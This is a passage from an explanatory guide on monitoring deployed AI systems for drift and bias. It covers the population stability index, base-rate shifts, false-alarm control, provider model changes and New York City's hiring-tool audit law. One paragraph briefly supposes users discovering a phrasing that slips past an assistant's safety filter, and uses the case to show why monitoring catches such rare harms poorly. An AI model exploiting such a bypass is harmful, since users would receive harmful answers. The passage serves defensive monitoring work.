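Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, in the outcomes, or in the relation between them, compared with when the system was tested. A common metric for drift in inputs or scores is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts cases into bins, such as ranges of experience, and compares each bin's share at the time of the test, *e*, with its share now, *a*:

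PSI = sum over bins of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

If half of the applicants had more than five years' experience during the test and 60% do now, the two bins have gone from 50/50 to 60/40, and

PSI = 0.1 × ln(0.6 / 0.5) + (−0.1) × ln(0.4 / 0.5) ≈ 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04

A rule of thumb from credit scoring treats a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 as a minor change and one above 0.25 as a major change. These limits don't account for sample size. With ten bins, 1,500 applications in the original test and 100 in the latest week, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.1.

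A large PSI doesn't mean anyone has been harmed. The company may have advertised on a site that more experienced people read, and the screen may be just as accurate for them. Harm can also increase while the PSI stays at zero. Suppose the warehouse job now requires a forklift licence, but nobody has updated the screen. The same sort of people apply and get the same scores, but many of those who pass can't do the job.

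The index also misses rare problems. If users discover a phrasing that gets past the assistant's filter, and its use rises from 10 to 60 requests in a million, that change adds only about 0.0001 to the PSI. Harmful answers from that phrasing could therefore increase sixfold without a noticeable change in the index. It makes sense to judge a new sample of cases when the PSI is high, and to keep to the scheduled samples even when it is low.

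### When only the base rates change

The share of qualified people in a group can change even if the screen works as before. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) analyzes how this affects fairness metrics. It assumes that within each group, the features of qualified people are distributed as before, and so are those of unqualified people. True and false positive rates then can't change, so a model that satisfied equalized odds still does. Selection rates and precision usually change because they depend on the share of qualified people.

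Suppose group B's base rate falls from 30% to 20%. Its selection rate becomes 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%, while group A's stays at 50%:

| Group B | Base rate 30% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 38% | 32% |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Precision | 63% | 50% |

A monitor that tracks only the impact ratio would raise an alarm, although the screen treats qualified people from both groups just as it did before. But the company can't dismiss the alarm without checking, because the selection rate would also be 32% if the base rate were still 30% and the true positive rate had fallen to 60% (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%). In that case, the screen would be rejecting twice as many of group B's qualified applicants as before.

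A steady impact ratio can be just as misleading. If group B's base rate rises to 40% while its true positive rate falls to 65%, its selection rate is 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 20% = 38%, and the ratio is still 0.76.

The monitoring data therefore show only that selection has become less equal, not why. To find the cause, recruiters need to judge new applications. A sample of about 50 qualified people from group B would give a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the true positive rate from 80% to 60%. If 20% to 30% of the group's applicants are qualified, recruiters would need to read roughly 170 to 250 of their applications to find that many. If the error rates haven't changed, the company should ask why fewer people from group B qualify. It may have added a requirement that the job doesn't need, or the recruiters may have started judging that group more harshly.

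Asiaee and Aryan propose a method that needs no new judgements. It estimates each group's current base rate from unlabelled data and sets separate cut-offs to equalise selection rates. It assumes that qualified people look the same in the data as they did before, and that unqualified people do too, which could easily be false in hiring. For example, if unqualified applicants start using chatbots to write better CVs, the false positive rate will rise, and the method will wrongly estimate that more applicants are qualified. Title VII would also bar US employers from using the separate cut-offs.

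They also prove that equal selection rates rarely stay equal when base rates change. When a useful screen has the same error rates in both groups, its selection rates stay equal only if both base rates change by the same number of percentage points. A company that aims for demographic parity should expect to keep adjusting the system.

### Why weekly checks raise false alarms

A system's results vary over time even when nobody changes it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites a model for diagnosing COVID-19 that hospital staff used for 19 weeks. The chance that it scored a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it was about 70% overall, but ranged from 66% to 74% during that time. People who monitor such a model have to decide which changes need a response.

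A significance test each week seems a natural way to decide, but the false alarms add up. If the screen treats both groups alike and each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

The company should expect two or three false alarms a year for each metric. If it tracks ten metrics, it will get one about every two weeks, and staff will probably learn to ignore them.

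Weekly tests also often miss real gaps. Suppose 1,500 applications arrive each quarter, or about 115 a week, with 77 from group A and 38 from group B. A weekly test would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a real 12-percentage-point gap in selection rates. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by 52 keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5%, but reduces the chance of detecting the gap in a given week to about 2%.

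The company could instead test all the data collected so far. This makes each test more sensitive, but if the company repeats the test every week at the 5% level, it still has about a one-in-three chance of a false alarm within a year. Averaging over all the data also delays detection of a new problem. If there is no gap for 40 weeks and then a ten-point gap for four weeks, the average gap is 0.9 points. Over the last 13 weeks alone, the average would be about 3 points. Using a shorter window reveals changes sooner but makes the estimates noisier.

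### Bounds that hold at all times

Some monitors avoid the build-up of false alarms by using wider error bounds. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two guarantees. A pointwise sound monitor gives an interval that has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true value at any one time. A uniformly sound monitor has a 95% chance that all its intervals contain the true value, however long it runs. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) points out that a monitor with only the pointwise guarantee will almost surely be wrong at some point if it runs forever.

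The simplest way to get the stronger guarantee is to divide up the permitted 5% in advance. Week *k* gets a false-alarm budget of

5% / (*k* × (*k* + 1))

which is 2.5% in week 1, 0.83% in week 2, and so on. The budgets for all future weeks add up to exactly 5%, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the company keeps checking. The price is a wider interval. By week 52, it has to extend 4.3 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96. With a year's 6,000 applications, the company would know the gap in selection rates to within about 5.8 points instead of 2.6.

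Henzinger and colleagues use more advanced mathematics to get narrower intervals, and their monitors update after every decision. In tests on bank lending and college admissions examples, each update took less than a millisecond, so speed is unlikely to be a problem.

The assumptions are harder to satisfy. Henzinger and colleagues treat the system as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current state, and those probabilities never change. If the monitor has data on only part of the state, such as an applicant's group but not their credit score, the system must also have reached a steady pattern. Someone must also know an upper limit on how long the starting state affects the system, which a hiring company probably won't know.

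Every monitor depends on assumptions about the future. Cano and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands tails every time until some unknown moment, and heads every time after that. A monitor can always calculate the share of tails so far, but it can't use that record to predict whether the change is about to come. Similarly, the hiring company can calculate exactly what share of each group its screen has selected, but its interval applies to next month's applicants only if the screen and the applicants stay the same. Starting a new count whenever someone changes the system is therefore sensible, as is keeping a shorter window running to catch changes that nobody reported.

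### Alarm limits and what happens next

An alarm limit has to be precise enough for software to apply. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which the rule "warn me if the groups' false positive rates differ by more than this amount" takes one line of code. Users can apply the rule to all past decisions or to a recent window. When there are few cases, they can also pull the estimate towards an expected value. For example, if a company expects 80% of qualified applicants to pass but only two of the first four do, it could add 20 imaginary applicants, 16 of whom pass. The estimated pass rate is then (2 + 16) / 24 = 75% instead of 50%. This prevents some early false alarms but also delays real ones.

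Baumeister and colleagues tried the tool on moderation decisions by the Google Play Store in December 2025, which Google has to report to a public EU database. Software made over 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80% and then approached 100% at weekends, perhaps because the German-speaking moderators were off work. An alarm set to go off below 80% would have done so repeatedly, so a company should find out how the share varies in a normal week before choosing a limit. The data don't show whether people or software made the better decisions.

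A set of rules for the two invented systems could look like this:

| Signal | Alarm limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in true positive rates, from applications that recruiters judge each quarter | 5 percentage points | Recruiters read every application the screen rejects |
| Impact ratio for each job over the last 13 weeks | A change that chance would produce less than once a year | An analyst has recruiters judge a new sample within two weeks |
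| Known harmful answer that engineers send through the assistant's filter every hour | One miss | The engineer on duty checks the filter, and the assistant stops automatically if nobody responds within 15 minutes |
| Report of serious harm | One report | A named manager decides the same day whether to switch the system off |

The hourly test would have revealed within an hour that the filter was off in March, instead of after nine days. Its limit can be strict because a working filter should block the same answer every time. The measured gap in true positive rates is much noisier. Even if recruiters judged all 1,500 applications each quarter and the screen had no real gap, the measured gap would exceed the five-point limit in about 18% of quarters. The company would have at least one false alarm in more than half of all years.

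That may be acceptable, since a false alarm only means some extra reading for the company, while people lose jobs if it misses a real gap. If the response to an alarm were shutting down an assistant that handles a million requests a month, it would be better to confirm a noisy result first. The limit should therefore depend on how disruptive the response is as well as on how much harm the company will tolerate.

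Escalation rules state who takes over when the first person doesn't respond or lacks the authority to act. They matter because detection can be much faster than the response, as it was in OpenAI's incident in September 2026.

Rollback means going back to an earlier version. The company has to keep that version working and practise the switch. It should also remember why it replaced the old version, because returning to the screen with a ten-point gap would make a six-point gap worse. If no earlier version is good enough, recruiters can take over the decisions for a while.

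Rollback doesn't help people the faulty version has already rejected. If group B's true positive rate fell by ten points and nobody noticed for a quarter, the screen would wrongly reject 15 more of the group's 150 qualified applicants. To find them, the company needs a record of which version made each decision. Monthly checks could limit the extra rejections to about five, but each check would have only a third as much data.

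### When the provider changes the model

Many companies can't roll back to an earlier version of a model because they rent it through an API, and the provider decides which versions remain available. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) studied how this affects bias audits by repeating the same audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 calls in total.

The audit examined venture screening, the choice of which startups to invest in. Language models read a pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Each comparison kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university. The 36 names suggested different genders and origins. Half the profiles listed Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half listed a less prestigious university in the same country. Each model made 5,400 decisions per pitch in each round.

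Of the four models in the first round, in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Facchini sent it identical prompts under the same dated identifier. The average amount by which founders from elite universities received more than others fell from €16,950 in 2025 to €12,966 in 2026. The model had also given founders with French names 0.3 standard deviations more than White Americans in 2025, but that advantage disappeared in 2026.

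A joint test of nine such effects showed that the overall pattern had changed (*p* = 0.005). But no single change was significant after Facchini corrected for testing nine effects and allowed for the small number of names. There was also no record of which model produced the 2025 responses. The study is therefore moderate evidence that the bias pattern changed while the identifier stayed the same, but it can't show why.

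The third round, five weeks after the second, shows how hard such changes are to interpret. GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same results. The advantage that Claude Fable 5.1 gave to founders from elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, although its identifier hadn't changed. Facchini repeated the test only once per model, so this could be ordinary variation. GPT-5.6 Sol's result rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. A company should therefore run its bias test several times on different days before it sets an alarm limit.

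Replacing a model can also move a bias to a part of the decision that the metric doesn't cover. Among funded startups, the gap in investment amounts between founders from elite and other universities fell from €30,435 with an older DeepSeek model to €9,403 with its successor. But the gap in how often the models invested grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the amounts for funded startups would have reported a large improvement.

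Some findings lasted longer. A degree from an elite university was an advantage in all 16 runs on the original pitch, across five providers. Facchini doesn't claim this is unfair, since such a degree may predict success. But the result suggests that a general conclusion from an audit of many models, such as "these models favour elite universities", can stay valid for longer than an exact figure from an audit of one model.

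Customers may get little warning of a change. Facchini also examined the public documents of six companies that supply models. Google stated no notice period for retiring its stable models, while other companies stated periods ranging from two or three weeks to six months. In the two cases where stated and actual periods could be compared, OpenAI and Mistral had stated six months but gave three. Since 8 October 2026, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, as it disclosed in a changelog. According to OpenAI's documents, infrastructure changes can also alter an unchanged model's output a few times a year. None of the public contracts promised that a particular model would stay the same, although large customers may negotiate better terms.

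### When to audit again

Facchini recommends repeating an audit when something changes instead of at fixed intervals. For a system like the hiring screen, good triggers would be:

- The provider announces that it will retire or redirect the model, or the responses carry a new version name.
- The company changes the prompt, the cut-off, a filter or the format of the CVs.
- The company starts using the system for a different kind of job, or in another country or language.
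- A new sample confirms an alarm, or someone reports serious harm.

Not every trigger needs a full audit. After a small change to the prompt, the company could rerun its main bias and accuracy tests, and test further only if the results change.

These triggers don't cover changes that nobody announces, which may be what happened to GPT-4.1. The company should also run a test regularly, with the same prompts and settings each time. A small test will detect only large changes. With 5,400 calls per run, Facchini could expect to detect a change of 0.1 standard deviations in the effect of gender or education. A test with 600 calls could detect a change of about 0.3 standard deviations. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids much of this problem, because the model changes only when the company changes it.

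### How many organisations check

The best figures on actual practice come from American hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report on a national survey in which 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, for example to identify patients likely to get worse. Among those hospitals, the shares that checked their models were:

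| Type of check | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

The share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for bias had risen from 44% a year earlier. After launch, 58.1% of hospitals monitored all or most of their models. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* leaves out "all or most" and states that only 58.1% monitored models.

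Most of the remaining hospitals answered "don't know" rather than reporting a lack of checks. This was the answer of 15% for accuracy, 21% for bias and 18% for monitoring. These answers are worrying because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has checked a model for bias, the results of any check are unlikely to lead to action.

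The true rates may be lower than those in the table, because only about half of the hospitals responded and they described their own practices. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the questions were about evaluation with the hospital's own data, which is better than relying on a vendor's results. But a hospital could answer yes whether it had made one brief comparison or monitored the system carefully for years.

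The figures also cover only predictive AI. According to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share in 2024. The most common use was writing notes from recordings of appointments. Hospitals can't simply extend the checks they use for risk scores to these notes, because checking for an invented symptom takes someone who was in the room or has time to listen to the recording. The hospital figures also provide little information about employers.

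## Reading a published audit: New York City's hiring tools

Most AI audits are confidential, but since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to publish the results of a yearly bias audit. Researchers have studied the published audits, and the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, has examined how the city enforces the law.

### What the law requires

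New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants, or employees up for promotion, when the employer relies on it heavily. An independent auditor must have tested the tool no more than a year before the employer uses it, and the employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

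The auditor calculates impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. A group's scoring rate can be very different from the share of its applicants who are selected. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them come from one group, the actual selection rates are 16% and 4%, and the ratio is 0.25.

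Before the city adopted the rule, Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits, warned that this metric could give misleading results when scores cluster around two values. Its comment was published with the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

The law sets no pass mark, and it does not require employers to do anything about a bad result, according to the official guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). In one of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other laws still prohibit discrimination.

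Using an unaudited tool every day for a year could, in theory, cost up to $546,500 in fines. The fine is up to $500 for the first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

Auditors may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must still publish its size and selection rate. In another of the city's examples, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. The auditor could have omitted this ratio, the only one in the example below 0.8. Ratios for such small groups are unstable, and one more selection would have raised this one to 0.90. But the exemption also lets auditors leave out the smallest groups' ratios every year.

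These requirements took effect in July 2023 and did not change in 2026. *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026) only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. Connecticut has passed a law that borrows from New York's and takes effect in October 2027. It requires notices but not bias audits (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026).

### What 116 audits contained

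Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one position. The city kept no public register, and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers saved it properly. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on these issues, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

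Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, but the tools in those audits weren't necessarily biased. An audit can contain 23 ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%. Suppose a perfectly fair tool selects half of all applicants, and the audit covers 100 people in each of the 14 combinations of sex and race. By chance alone, the highest selection rate would typically be about 58% and the lowest about 42%, for a ratio of roughly 0.7. The city doesn't require auditors to test whether a gap is statistically significant.

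The other counts look less alarming. An earlier study of 13 reports, which Gerchick and colleagues cite, found that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. In the larger collection, none of the low ratios came from comparing all men with all women. Among the comparisons by race, or by race and sex, that included a low ratio, 41% had a non-White group with a rate less than four-fifths of a White group's. The rest showed no clear pattern. The results probably reflect both real gaps and noise, and the reports rarely give enough information to separate them.

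Missing data make the ratios even harder to interpret. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had more applicants with missing data than without. Where the number of unknown applicants was available, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all those applicants belonged to the group being measured and the tool rejected them. The share falls to 28% if they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants. The 28% is more useful because the first assumption can't be true of every group at once, but it still only shows how many ratios could have been below 0.8.

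More than half of the audits (54%) contained an impact ratio above 1, which the city's definition rules out because it divides each group's rate by the highest rate. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, and this choice can decide the result. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of a large one and 42% of a third. Compared with the small group, the third group's ratio is 0.70. If the auditor excludes the small group and uses the large one, the ratio is 0.84.

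### Whose applicants the numbers describe

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the source for the remaining 9%. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such an audit can't detect bias in the tool, because any gap comes from the random numbers. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

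The city allows test data when there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit, but it has not defined that phrase or set any standard for the test data. An employer whose records fall short because it doesn't ask applicants about race and sex can also use test data. An employer that never asks can therefore get an easier audit than one that does. The city does not let auditors fill in the missing data by inferring race from names.

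Historical data can also come mostly from other companies. The rules let an employer rely on an audit that pools several employers' records if it contributed some of its own or is using the tool for the first time. The employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports posted by different employers, and think reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools made by HireVue probably drew on the same analyses. Someone applying to JetBlue can't tell from such a report how JetBlue's applicants fared, and employers often set different cut-offs for the same tool.

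Pooling can hide adverse impact in individual positions, as it did at pymetrics, but a single position may have too few applicants to analyze by group. In its comment on the draft rule, the hospital group NYU Langone Health reported receiving 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, or about 29 for each. Spread evenly over 14 combinations of sex and race, that is about two per combination. Pooling similar jobs at one employer therefore seems a reasonable compromise, but pooling cashiers at one company with engineers at another is much harder to justify.

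Some companies nevertheless drew sweeping conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

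In interviews for an earlier study, auditors said they had serious difficulty getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law leaves so much room for interpretation that bad actors could choose whichever data look best.

### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a violation

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. These figures don't show that nearly all of the companies are breaking the law.

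The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this definition. If the hiring company's screen rejects everyone below a cut-off, the law covers it and the company needs an audit. Another employer using the same software probably wouldn't need one if its recruiters gave the score the same weight as experience and references.

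Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives a score, so a missing audit doesn't show whether the employer is breaking the law. Researchers who studied the first reports called this situation "null compliance". The hiring company could argue that its screen is exempt now that recruiters review every rejection. But if the recruiters correct only a third of the wrongful rejections, as in the planted-error test, the screen still decides most cases in practice. An inspector would need the company's records to judge the argument.

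Employers may also have lawful reasons for not publishing an audit. The law applies only to jobs connected with an office in the city, and not to tools that search for people who haven't applied. An employer that gets a bad result can stop using the tool and publish nothing, so the published audits may make hiring tools look better than they were. The law may also have persuaded employers to drop their worst tools, a benefit that published audits wouldn't show.

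### What the Comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that the system was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results.

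If all 17 were real violations, the city found about one in 17, but nobody has established how many were real. The 32 companies came from Cornell University and ACLU lists of employers with published audits, so neither review gives a violation rate for employers in general, least of all for those that published no audit.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. The Comptroller's staff tested this system by calling 311, the city's general hotline, with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

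A few months earlier, the department's then-commissioner had told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The test calls suggest this was weak evidence of compliance. Applicants are also unlikely to complain when an employer ignores its duty to tell them about the tool.

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources meant it mostly handled complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better complaint handling and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had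 identified. Mayuga had also testified that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. This lack of expertise and resources helps explain the department's record, but it also makes its confidence about compliance less persuasive.

The people who explain the audit to employers also have a financial interest. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits and produced 20% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, including all those with unexplained duplicate results. DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers on compliance, and Cunningham and Witt also work for a law firm. All of them advise employers to prepare for tougher enforcement, which would bring these firms business. Their accounts of the Comptroller's findings are probably reliable because they agree, but their predictions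 deserve more caution.

Independent evidence gives some reason to expect a change. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It also has more money, more staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published their study in 2025.

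### Seven questions for an audit report

The weaknesses of New York's audits suggest what to ask about any published audit of an AI system:

| Question | A useful answer | A problem in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data? | The share of records from this organisation's own use, and how the auditor made any test data | Some reports don't show how much of the data came from the employer |
| Which version? | A version number, the date of first use and the period the data cover | Researchers couldn't find the date of first use for 86% of audits |
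| Which unit? | Separate results for each job, or for a stated group of similar jobs | The job was unclear in 62% of audits |
| How much is missing? | The number of people of unknown group, and how many of them the tool selected | Auditors have to report only the number |
| What threshold? | Results at the cut-off the organisation really uses, with a named comparison group | Scoring tools need results only at the median |
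| Who paid? | The auditor's name, the client, and any other business between them | 3.4% of audits didn't name the auditor |
| What changed as a result? | Who read the report, what they decided, and the results of a new test | The law requires no action |

The source of the data is the best place to start, because if the scores were random, the other answers hardly matter.

New York City bars auditors who helped to develop or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. But it has no list of approved auditors, and a vendor may arrange the audit of its own product. An audit deserves more scepticism when the client who paid for it also chose which months or regions to include.

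Later audits in New York often don't show what changed, though they should. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some of the successors appeared to reuse data from the same period. Even with new data, a ratio that rises from 0.76 to 0.85 could reflect a better tool, a different mix of jobs or chance. Readers can't tell which without version numbers and results for each job.

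Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency keep all audits, including old ones, in a public archive. This would keep reports from disappearing, but it would not reveal employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt unless they also had to register the tool and explain why the law doesn't cover it.

Even a report that answers all seven questions might not show whether the software is fairer than the people it replaced. One commenter on the city's draft rule objected that nobody audits recruiters, who reject applicants after a ten-second glance at a CV. Employers that kept the records could publish the same ratios for their recruiters' earlier decisions.
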